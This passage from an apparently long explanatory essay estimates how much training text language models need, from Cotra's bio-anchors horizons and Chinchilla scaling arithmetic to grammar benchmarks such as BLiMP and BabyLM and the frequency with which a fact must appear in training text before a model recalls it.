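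Most of that range has little to do with language itself. Cotra thinks learning to write grammatical, vaguely sensible English has a horizon closer to one token than to several minutes. Even a model that handles customer service calls would need a horizon no longer than a call.

Cotra's long horizons come from her view that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens amount to about 3,000 years of reading at human speed, yet it was much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. Cotra doubts that researchers can design by hand a training method that matches human learning, so training would have to produce a model that is itself a good learner. Evolution selected good learners over generations that lasted months or years, so finding out which of two models learns better might take that long too.

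Real training would probably mix horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a share q of the data points has the shortest horizon, a share q of the remainder has a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 80 percent and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if q is 20 percent.

The horizon mattered less for Cotra's own question. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that keeping only a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast date, because the effects of shorter and longer horizons cancel out. It attributes most of the error in Cotra's report to algorithmic progress, which was about 200 percent a year instead of the expected 30 percent or so. With that progress included, the computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year. At this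 rate, a horizon a thousand times longer delays the forecast date by only about three years, but it still multiplies the experience required by a thousand.

### Data points in text

A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, so it is natural to count each token as one data point. By this measure, the brain-sized model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens, about a quarter more than the 5.1 × 10¹⁴ that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the indexed web. The Chinchilla team's later rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

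If a data point is one second of reading, or 3 to 4 words, then 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points come to about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens. If each data point is instead 32 seconds of reading, the median short horizon, the total is about 9 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Converting the longer horizons into tokens makes little sense, since a year of experience could consist mostly of simulated work or games.

The definition of a data point is partly a matter of convention. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, so its 300 billion training tokens could also count as about 146 million data points. A scaling law fitted to either count has the same exponent, and only the constant in front changes. A chart on which parameters and data points are roughly equal is therefore not evidence that a brain with 10¹⁵ parameters needs 10¹⁵ data points. If each data point were a stretch of a thousand tokens, the same reasoning would give 10¹².

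Cotra deals with this by multiplying by H, but she uses the same K and α for every horizon. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that a model learns as much from a single verdict on a year's work as from feedback on one token.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* has no separate term for the horizon, but its estimates have the same uncertainty. It puts a model that can match anything the brain does within a second at 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters. That range spans four orders of magnitude, but the range for data spans fourteen because the estimate covers tasks with very different feedback. Text prediction, where feedback is rich and constant, is at the low end of the data range.

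### Efficient training and useful capability

For a given model size, rules such as K × P^α give the amount of data beyond which a developer would use computation better by enlarging the model. Critics of the brain comparison have objected that these rules don't establish how much data a useful capability needs. A model with 10¹⁵ parameters and 10¹⁵ data points might be far better than necessary, and one with 10¹³ of each might already be good enough.

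Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 6.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens has an excess loss of about 0.012 nats. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 7,000 tokens to recognise such a model's writing, so the brain-sized standard is much stricter than a test of holding a conversation or answering questions. If a model with a hundredth of the parameters were good enough, Cotra's rule would give 16 trillion tokens, which is fewer than the German and English model described earlier processed in its first phase.

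Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting text than even small models. This contradicts one defence of the brain-sized figure, which was that GPT models, on the trend at the time, would reach human level at text prediction with about 10¹⁵ parameters and 10¹⁵ data points.

Defenders also argued that evolution presumably used computation efficiently, so an efficiently trained model is the right comparison for a brain. But evolution faced a different trade-off. A longer childhood gives an animal more chances to die before it reproduces, and it slows population growth. Adding synapses may therefore have been easier for evolution than adding years of learning. Defenders answered that evolution always has competing goals, and that people still learn something by comparing its designs with human ones. They pointed out that Cotra's comparison already treats evolution as about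 ten times better than human designers. However, her tenfold adjustment applies to operations per second and does not correct the balance between size and experience.

Human lifetimes suggest that this balance is very different in people. Cotra counts about a billion seconds from infancy to a person's most productive age, around 32. Even if each data point lasts only a second, her rule gives a brain-sized model 650,000 times that much experience. She gives a weight of only 5 percent to an estimate based on the computation in one human lifetime. One reason is that it would have made it quite likely that transformative AI was possible with about as much computation as was used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

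### Whether a larger model could learn from less

The same comparison can support the opposite conclusion, that a brain-sized model would need less data than current models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people learn from so little data partly because their brains are so large. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses. If each corresponds to one parameter, the brain is about 15 times the rumoured size of Claude Mythos, one of the largest AI models. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, so a large brain benefits animals with limited lifespans even if it wastes computation.

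Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel rejects the size argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He says that under the Chinchilla law, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than current models, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

His figure follows from the compute-optimal split, which makes the law's size term β/α times its data term, B/D^β. The excess loss is therefore

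(1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

With infinitely many parameters, the size term is zero, and the data term can be as large as the whole excess loss was before. If D∞ is the number of tokens that now gives the same loss, then

B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and so D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The original constants give a saving of about 8.5-fold, and the refit gives about 7.1-fold. Restoring the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded lowers the refit's figure to about 5-fold. The saving is the same for every target loss because A, B and E have dropped out.

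A finite increase in model size saves less data than an unlimited one. Making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger, the post's figure for the brain, reduces the data needed about fourfold. Under the refit, a model trained on 100 million tokens, whatever its size, does no better than a compute-optimal model trained on about 700 million.

This also makes it less important how many parameters a synapse corresponds to. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021), whom the post cites, imitated a single cortical neuron with an artificial network of 5 to 8 layers, so the brain could be equivalent to a much larger model than its synapse count suggests. If Patel's calculation applies, even a model that large would reduce the number of tokens needed by no more than about tenfold.

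### What the tenfold figure assumes

Patel's estimate explicitly starts from a compute-optimal model, but developers often train smaller models on much more text because small models are cheaper to run. Limited size adds more to these models' loss than limited text does, so extra parameters save more data. Under the refit, a model with 10 billion parameters and 23 trillion training tokens has a size term of 0.160 nats and a data term of 0.027. A model with infinitely many parameters would reach the same loss with about 115 billion tokens, a 200-fold saving (about 90-fold with the original constants). Size can therefore explain more of the gap for these smaller models than in Patel's estimate, but 115 billion tokens is still over a thousand times what a twelve-year-old has heard.

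The post makes a similar point about self-driving cars. It estimates that the computer in a current Tesla can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain, and suggests that this is a major reason such systems need so much driving data.

The calculation also depends on the size and data terms simply adding up. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger model gets no more out of each token than a small one does. If it did, the data term would shrink as the model grew, and the saving could be larger. But combining the terms differently can also make the saving smaller. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses an older scaling law, which Kaplan, McCandlish and others published in 2020:

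L = [(N_c/N)^r + D_c/D]^(α_D).

N_c, D_c and α_D are fitted constants, and r is the ratio of the size exponent to the data exponent. The same derivation gives a saving of a factor of 1 + 1/r, which is only two- to threefold for the values of r that the estimate considers (0.5 to 1).

Neither result has much experimental support for a learner like the brain, which gets very little text for its size. The Chinchilla runs stopped at 16 billion parameters, and the refit omits the five runs with very little text for the model's size.

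Patel's calculation also keeps the training method fixed. Other methods could change how much a model gains from its size, for example by using stronger regularisation, which discourages a large model from memorising a small corpus. The post relies on such a difference when it describes the brain as a huge, sparse network whose learning procedure suits scarce data. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post criticises, agrees that it is coherent to explain the brain's ability to learn from less data by likening it to an enormous language model. He thinks this explanation is wrong, because the brain keeps learning throughout life and its cortical circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model.

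## Grammar and comprehension tests on models trained with more and more text

Researchers can measure how much text a capability requires more directly by experiment than by calculating it from the loss curve or the size of the brain. They train one kind of model on corpora of increasing size, give every model the same test, and plot the scores against the amount of text. If the learning curve reaches the human score, they can read off how much text it took. Otherwise they have to extrapolate, which requires assumptions much like those behind the Chinchilla law.

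Most of these experiments test grammar, because even a model trained on a few million words gets some of it right. Scores on tests of comprehension and world knowledge follow a very different curve from grammar scores as the amount of training text grows.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

The usual grammar test consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences with one small difference that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". Researchers use the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of each sentence, then check whether the grammatical one is more probable. This works even on models too weak to follow instructions. A model that has learned no grammar would get about half the pairs right. Because the two sentences have nearly the same words and meaning, topic and vocabulary have little effect on the comparison.

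The best-known collection is the 2020 Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP). It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, generated from templates and grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. These include subject–verb agreement and quantifiers, which are tested with pairs such as the acceptable "Nobody ate more than two cookies" and the unacceptable "Nobody ate at least two cookies" for quantifiers.

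BLiMP has two human scores. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that twenty paid participants each judged 335 of the benchmark's sentence pairs. Individually, they agreed with the benchmark's answers just under 90 percent of the time, but their pooled answers agreed 96 percent of the time. A model that scores 86 percent is therefore close to the individual score but ten points below the pooled one.

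The method also treats the more probable sentence as the grammatical one, but probability and grammaticality don't always match. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, give examples of both kinds of mismatch. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, though hardly anyone would say it. People sometimes say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", which is ungrammatical. Pairing similar sentences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

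### A projection from recurrent networks

In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) made an early estimate of how much text human-level grammar requires. They trained 125 LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The training corpora were Wikipedia samples of 2, 10, 20, 40 or 80 million words, with five samples and five network sizes for each corpus size. They tested whether the models could make verbs and reflexive pronouns agree with the right noun, using a set of minimal pairs older than BLiMP.

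The models needed very little text to handle simple cases. When the verb stood next to its subject, their accuracy averaged 95.6 percent after training on 2 million words and over 99 percent after 10 million. Other constructions improved slowly or not at all. For reflexive pronouns separated from their noun by a relative clause, accuracy stayed between 61 and 76 percent regardless of the size of the corpus or the network. In short coordinated phrases such as "the authors laugh and have books", increasing the training text from 10 million to 80 million words made no measurable difference.

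Eight constructions remained below human accuracy, and for these van Schijndel and colleagues extended the curve. They assumed that every doubling of the text removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If that fraction is c and the error rate at D₀ tokens is e₀, then after k doublings

e = e₀ × (1 − c)^k and D = D₀ × 2^k.

Eliminating k gives the number of tokens for a target error rate e:

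D = D₀ × (e₀/e)^(1/b), where b = −log₂(1 − c).

This is a power law, like the data term of the Chinchilla law, with b as the data exponent and no irreducible error. When each doubling removes only a few percent of the errors, b is small and the power 1/b is enormous. Suppose a model makes errors on 30 percent of pairs after 40 million tokens and has to get down to 10 percent:

| Errors removed by each doubling | Doublings needed | Tokens needed |
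|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 | 1.2 billion |
| 10% | 10.4 | 55 billion |
| 5% | 21.4 | 110 trillion |
| 2% | 54.4 | 9 × 10²³ |

Van Schijndel and colleagues based their main estimate on the rate of improvement between 20 and 40 million words, the doubling that had brought the largest overall improvement. At that rate, every remaining construction would need over 10 billion tokens to reach human accuracy. They also concluded that most constructions would need trillions of tokens to reach 99.99 percent accuracy. This understates the figures in their appendix, where nine of the eleven constructions need at least 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens and the other two need about 700 billion.

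The second target, 99.99 percent accuracy, is much stricter than human performance, since people get agreement wrong nearly 25 percent of the time in some contexts. For verbs that follow a long coordinated phrase, the estimated training data needed rises from 10¹⁰ tokens for human accuracy to 2 × 10¹⁹ for 99.99 percent.

The results for short coordinated phrases show how fragile the method is. The rate of improvement between 20 and 40 million words gives a projection of 9 × 10³¹ tokens for human accuracy, while the rate between 40 and 80 million gives 10²². Errors rose between 10 and 20 million words, so at that rate no amount of text would be enough. The two finite projections correspond to about 80 and 47 doublings. If the error rate had to fall to a third, for example, they would follow from reductions of 1.4 and 2.3 percent per doubling, so a difference of less than one percentage point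 in the measured rate changes the projection by ten orders of magnitude. The paper's statistical tests found no evidence that either doubling behind the finite projections changed accuracy on this construction, so the projections for it are probably extrapolations of noise.

The paper concluded more broadly that more text would not fix these errors but that better designs might. It cited results from two Transformers, the type of network that nearly all current language models use. GPT, trained on a billion words, and BERT, trained on 3.3 billion, did no better than the LSTMs on seven of ten agreement constructions. The comparison put BERT at a disadvantage, because BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides and here it was given only the words before the verb. Another researcher got much better results by giving it the rest of the sentence too.

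### Grammar levels off before comprehension

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) drew learning curves for several abilities. It used versions of RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, with three versions for each amount of text. The last point on the curves was the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words.

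On BLiMP, most of the improvement came between 1 million and 100 million words. At 100 million words, the models scored within 9 points of individual people, and further text added only 6 points. Agreement was easiest, with nearly all the gains between 1 and 10 million words. Performance on questions and other structures that move a word far from its usual place improved more gradually, up to 100 million words. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that agreement usually connects nearby words and many sentences contain several instances of it. The models had not learned the quantifier pairs even after 30 billion words.

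The researchers also froze each model, trained a small classifier to read features such as parts of speech or grammatical relations from its internal representations, and measured how well the classifier did. By this measure, the models made 90 percent of the attainable improvement with fewer than 20 million words of training text, and with about 10 million for purely syntactic features. "Attainable" is relative to the best model in the experiment, usually the RoBERTa trained on 30 billion words, so the percentage doesn't show how close the models came to human performance. A version of the method that also accounted for the classifier's complexity gave a similar curve.

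Comprehension followed a different curve. Zhang and colleagues used five tasks from SuperGLUE, which include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and deciding whether one statement follows from another. On most of them, scores improved fastest above a billion words, and on at least four of the five they showed no clear sign of levelling off at 30 billion. The researchers expected further gains from 10 to 100 times as much text, or 300 billion to 3 trillion words. They concluded that these tasks require more than grammar, including knowledge of the world, which models acquire slowly from text. Scores on one of the classifier tasks, which tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to, also began to improve substantially only after a billion words.

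The last stretch of these curves is the least certain. No model was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and the largest corpus adds news and web pages to the books and Wikipedia, so the kind of text changes along with the amount. The models were also trained on labelled examples of each comprehension task, which the word counts don't include.

Accuracy on some comprehension tests barely improves with more training text. Van Schijndel and colleagues cite an experiment in which a BERT-like model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Increasing its training corpus 32-fold, from 562 million to 18 billion words, raised its accuracy only from 81.7 to 82.3 percent. A single token requirement for "comprehension" is therefore no more meaningful than one for "answering factual questions".

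### Chinese grammar in a single pass

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ZhoBLiMP, a Chinese counterpart of BLiMP with 118 sets of minimal pairs covering 15 phenomena. They trained 20 models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion or 3 billion tokens from Chinese books. Each model made only one pass over its corpus, so the counts of unique and processed tokens are the same, which is rare in this kind of experiment.

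The scores rose by an average of 14 points between 10 and 100 million tokens. Increasing the corpus to 1 billion tokens added at least another 5 points for most models and 10 for the largest. Tripling it to 3 billion added little. Liu and colleagues estimate that a score of about 80 percent requires a billion tokens and a model with roughly 500 million parameters. Their best model scored 83.0 percent, level with Qwen2.5-32B, a commercial model with over 20 times as many parameters and a much larger corpus. Native speakers agreed with the expected answers 94.6 percent of the time.

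Much of the apparent conflict between a billion tokens and the 100 million words usually quoted for English comes from how text is counted, because the English experiments typically went through their corpora 20 times or more. To check this, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens for four epochs. It scored 77.3 percent on this test, up from about 73 percent after one epoch and close to the 78 percent reached after a single pass through a billion different tokens.

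In one comparison for English, a model with 125 million parameters scored 75 percent on BLiMP after 20 passes over 100 million tokens, and a slightly larger model scored 76 percent after one and a half passes over about 200 billion tokens. For small models that predict the next token, BLiMP scores seem to stop improving with more text while they are still well below human level.

Every model tested, including those with billions of parameters, scored more than 20 points below humans on each of reflexive pronouns, ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can supply) and quantifiers. The best score on ellipsis was 54 percent, against 92 percent for people. Quantifier accuracy among the Qwen2.5 models rose from 32 percent with half a billion parameters to 71 percent with 32 billion, so size may help where extra text did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that these phenomena depend on the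 wider conversation as well as on sentence structure. They are cautious about the results because each phenomenon has only two to six sets of pairs.

The researchers also tested saved versions of the models from different points in training. On several phenomena, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then recovering after about 100 million tokens. In one case, a model first learned to favour a phrase that was common on its own, and only later learned that the rest of the sentence ruled it out. Such curves violate the assumption of constant error reduction, and a forecaster who measured only the falling part would conclude that no amount of text is enough.

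Versions of a model saved partway through a long training run are a poor substitute for models trained separately on less text. In the 3-billion-token runs, accuracy on most phenomena hardly changed during the first 100 million tokens, even though finished models trained on 100 million tokens did much better than those trained on 10 million. A likely reason is that the training schedule gradually increased the size of the adjustments to the model's weights over the first tenth of each run, which in the long runs lasted until 300 million tokens.

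### BabyLM

The organisers of the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, instead fix the amount of text, and entrants look for the model that learns most from it. The main English tracks allow a corpus of 100 million words ("Strict") or 10 million ("Strict-Small"), according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). The organisers supply a corpus of speech recorded around children, other conversations, film subtitles, children's books and articles from a simplified Wikipedia, but entrants may use their own text instead.

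The first two editions did not limit epochs. Since 2025, a Strict model may process at most a billion words in total, counting repetitions, and a Strict-Small model at most 100 million, which usually means ten epochs. Choshen and colleagues give two reasons for the limit. They consider it implausible that a child learns from the same sentence hundreds of times, though memory might allow some repetition. Using more computation had also been improving results in the competition, which gave well-funded teams an advantage.

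Entrants may train their models on text generated by other models on an approved list. The generated text counts towards the entrant's word limit, but the text used to train those other models does not, and there is no restriction on its size. An entry could therefore benefit indirectly from a far larger corpus than the limit allows.

The table gives BLiMP scores for leading entries and, for 2026, two models from Meyer's *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). These two models learn how to divide words into tokens during training instead of using a fixed tokenizer. The earlier scores come from Bazin and colleagues.

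| Model | Edition | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 2023 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT | 2024 | 71% or 81% | 86% |
| AMLM hard decay | 2025 | 71% | – |
| Simple Diffusion | 2025 | – | 77% |
| SubSegGPT | 2026 | 69% | 78% |
| SubSegDeBERTa | 2026 | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-2, for comparison | 2026 | 65% | 75% |

GPT-BERT has two scores at 10 million words because the retrospective's text and appendix give different ones. A public leaderboard for the 2026 Strict-Small track shows similar results. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten leading entries scored between 67 and 73 percent on BLiMP in a snapshot from 8 September. The 2026 workshop takes place in late October.

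GPT-BERT has the best score, 86 percent, which is about what the original RoBERTa achieved with 300 times as many words. Better training methods can therefore reduce the number of unique tokens needed for a given grammar score by a factor of more than 100. GPT-BERT was trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones, and entrants at the time could run as many epochs as they wanted. The newer entries score lower, perhaps because repetition is now limited, but comparisons between years are unreliable because the evaluation software differs.

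Bazin and colleagues also note that models that fill in hidden words do better on BLiMP than models that only predict the next word. Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because a model that fills in hidden words can use the end of a sentence to judge its beginning. A next-word model has to assign a probability to each word before seeing what follows, which is closer to what a listener does.

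### What the BabyLM models still cannot do

BabyLM entries also take tests of other abilities, and most of those scores are close to guessing. The results for Meyer's SubSegDeBERTa are typical:

| Test | Chance | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 50% | 64.7% | 78.2% |
| BLiMP Supplement (further grammar, questions and reference) | 50% | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 50% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
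| EWoK (elementary world knowledge) | 50% | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| Entity Tracking (where things are after several moves) | 20% | 17.9% | 22.3% |
| GlobalPIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 37.5% | 33.7% | 40.0% |

With ten times the text, the model gained over 13 points on BLiMP and fewer than 7 on each of the last four tests. Other training methods do little to change this. The highest scores among the ten leaderboard entries that Yang and colleagues compared were 29.4 percent on Entity Tracking and 40.7 percent on GlobalPIQA. So a corpus can bring a model within a few points of people on one set of sentence pairs and still leave it almost unable to keep track of a key that someone has moved from a drawer to a box.

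Making the model larger helps with some of these abilities. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10, 25, 50 and 100 million words, for ten epochs each. BLiMP scores levelled off fairly early as the models grew, and the largest models did worse when trained on the smallest corpora. COMPS scores kept rising with model size through much of the range, especially with 50 million words or more. The researchers suggest that COMPS depends on remembering many associations between things and their properties, and that extra parameters provide room for them.

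These results also bear on whether a brain-sized model could learn from less text. The largest models fitted their training text best, but when they had little text, this didn't improve their grammar, a sign that they were memorising. Extra parameters alone don't make a model as data-efficient as a child, at least under ordinary training.

Gülbahar and colleagues got better results from models that pass each token through the same layers many times, which adds computation without adding parameters. With 100 million words of training text, one such model with 124 million parameters scored higher than a standard model with 1.22 billion on BLiMP but lower on COMPS.

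### Models as evidence about children

Whether 100 million words are enough matters to linguists because it bears on the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The argument is that the speech children hear is compatible with many possible grammars, yet all children arrive at essentially the same one, so they must be born with constraints specific to language. It would be weakened if a model without such constraints learned the same grammar from the same amount of speech. Some researchers think language models have already refuted it.

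Bazin and colleagues reviewed the experiments in September 2026 and found that they don't support this conclusion. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matched people on any of the grammar benchmarks, and the gap was widest for the constructions at the centre of the dispute. The classic example is forming questions. Children learn to turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into "Can the dog that is barking swim?" rather than moving the first auxiliary verb, which would give "Is the dog that barking can swim?"

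In one experiment, models trained on about 10 million words of conversations with children learned to form questions from examples that fitted two rules, moving the sentence's first auxiliary or moving the main clause's auxiliary. The second rule is the correct one. The researchers then tested the models on sentences for which the rules gave different answers. A Transformer followed the correct rule in 26 percent of cases and an LSTM in 15 percent, and both usually moved the first auxiliary instead.

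Another benchmark, PoSH-Bench, consists of minimal pairs for constructions that come up in this debate. GPT-2 models trained on child-oriented text scored 65 percent with 10 million words, 64 percent with 30 million and 69 percent with 50 million. Their accuracy on question formation was barely above chance at all three sizes. Overall accuracy improved more slowly than on BLiMP, whose average includes many easier and more frequent constructions.

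The retrospective also questions how closely the models' training resembles a child's. Researchers disagree about what a realistic corpus contains. Only about 19 percent of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner was trained on no child-directed speech. Models trained on 4.3 million words of child-directed speech got the same BLiMP score, 61 percent, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. That inference is uncertain, because child-oriented text did help on PoSH-Bench, where models scored 65 percent with it and 49 percent with 10 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues also caution that the failure of current models doesn't prove that learning grammar requires inborn knowledge of it.

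### Failures with far more text than a child hears

Ziv and colleagues asked whether more text would solve the problem. They tested eight models, including one they had trained themselves on Wikipedia text, using 10,000 sentence pairs for each of three constructions. The smallest training corpus had 8.6 million tokens, which they equate with ten months of a child's language input at 30,000 words a day. BERT's roughly 3.5 billion tokens correspond to 320 years, GPT-2's 8 billion to 730 years, and Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3b's 9 trillion to over 800,000 years.

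| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board movement | Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday? | Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved Ann yesterday? |
| Parasitic gap | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon. | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon. |
| That-trace effect | Who did you say that Sue loves? | Who did you say that loves Sue? |

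All the models except LLaMA gave the higher probability to the ungrammatical version in the large majority of cases. Taken at face value, this means a model needs between 8 billion and 9 trillion tokens to learn these constructions. Even the lower figure is 80 times the BabyLM limit. The range doesn't reflect the amount of text alone, because LLaMA is also newer and larger than GPT-2. Ziv and colleagues add that the training text of recent commercial models may include academic papers that discuss the that-trace effect.

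The researchers call their criterion extremely lenient, since any difference in favour of the grammatical version counts as success. But it is demanding in one way, because it compares the probabilities of two different words where the sentences diverge, such as "soon" and "you" after "annoy". "You" is much more common in that position, so a model that has learned something about parasitic gaps can still fail if it has not learned the construction well enough to outweigh the ordinary word frequencies.

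The Transformer trained on conversations with children mostly failed the newer test of across-the-board movement. In an earlier test with different templates, the same model chose the grammatical version 69 percent of the time, according to the figures in Bazin and colleagues. Either the templates or the details of the scoring must have made a large difference.

The that-trace effect gives a rough idea of how much evidence for a grammatical rule a text contains. Ziv and colleagues cite an analysis of 11,308 utterances addressed to children. Among questions without "that", 159 were about the object, like "Who did you say Sue loves?", and 13 were about the subject, like "Who did you say loves Sue?". Two such questions included "that", and neither was about the subject.

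A learner can infer almost nothing from that absence. If there were no rule against subject questions with "that", the ratio of 13 to 159 would predict only about 0.16 of them alongside the two others. Their absence would be surprising, with a probability of about 5 percent, if the expected number were about 3, which would take roughly 200,000 utterances. Even at ten words per utterance, that is only about two million words.

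The estimate rests on two observed questions and assumes a learner that already knows what to count. But if it is even roughly right, a child hears enough to notice the gap, and GPT-2's failure after 8 billion tokens is due more to how it learns than to how much text it was trained on.

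## How often a fact must appear before a model learns it

Verbs agree with their subjects in nearly every English sentence, so any paragraph gives a model examples of agreement. Few paragraphs mention that Dante was born in Florence, and most facts appear far less often. This difference in frequency probably explains much of why, in the experiments above, grammar scores levelled off at about 100 million words while scores on tests of world knowledge were still close to chance.

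A model usually has to meet a fact many times before it can recall it. Suppose it needs k exposures, meaning k passages that state the fact, and the fact occurs f times per token of training text. Training then takes about

D = k / f

tokens. These are processed tokens, because a second pass over the same passage gives the model another exposure.

| How often the fact occurs | Tokens for 100 exposures | Tokens for 1,000 exposures |
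|---|---|---|
| Once in a million tokens | 10⁸ | 10⁹ |
| Once in a billion | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Once in 10 billion | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Once in a trillion | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |

If a fact occurs once in a billion tokens and a model must see it 100 times to learn it, the model must train on 10¹¹ tokens, a third of what GPT-3 processed. If the fact is ten times rarer and the model must see it 1,000 times, the total rises to 10¹³ tokens, a little under half of what the German and English model processed in its first phase.

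The formula also shows how much more text a model needs to learn more facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) ranked 65,026 scholarly concepts by how often they occur and found that frequency falls roughly as rank to the power 1.23. If facts follow the same pattern and all need the same number of exposures, learning ten times as many takes about 17 times as much text. In niche topics the exponent was 3 to 4. With an exponent of 3, learning ten times as many would take a thousand times as much text.

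### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how recall depends on frequency in real training text. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they identified the main entity in the question and in the answer, such as Dante and Florence, and counted the training documents that mentioned both. The models answered without any reference text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25 percent of the TriviaQA questions right when about 10 documents mentioned both entities and over 55 percent when about 10,000 did.

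That is roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents. At this rate, a corpus five times larger with the same mix of text would add about 7 points, and raising accuracy on a question from 25 to 55 percent would take a thousand times as much text. The English part of BLOOM's corpus is 490 gigabytes, or about 110 billion tokens. A thousand times that is about a fifth of Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the text on the whole indexed web. These estimates assume that a model would learn a rare fact as well as it learns today's common facts if as many documents mentioned it.

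The document counts are approximate. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Ten counted documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

Questions about rare things might also be inherently harder. To test this, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web collection C4. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30 percent of the corpus, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions about rare things, because both models did poorly on them.

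Their best-known result is an estimate of how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The accuracy of the BLOOM models on these questions rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line gave over 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, although the paper's introduction mentions 10¹⁵. Neither figure can be converted into tokens, because the estimate varies only the size of the model and keeps the training text the same. The comparison also favors the human raters, who could see the relevant Wikipedia text, while the models had to answer from memory.

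### Rare facts in newer models

In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia report that failures on rare facts persist even though larger models do better on average.

To measure the effects of model size and topic frequency, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 references against catalogues. Across the 16 models in the main analysis, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in the size of the Llama models. Across all four model families, it rose by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in publications. By these figures, a model 2.3 times as large would be about as accurate on a topic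 with a tenth as many publications.

That probably understates how much exposures matter. A topic with ten times as many publications also has more papers to remember, so each paper gets fewer than ten times as many mentions. Smith and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve, which is shallow at the bottom. If accuracy on rare questions follows such a curve, a straight line through low scores, like the one for BLOOM, could overstate the model size needed.

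In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a preprint from the company Pine AI, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of model size, across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, which suggests that improved training methods have done little to improve knowledge of rare facts. But Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which builds some of the dependence on size into the test.

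### Knowledge stored per parameter

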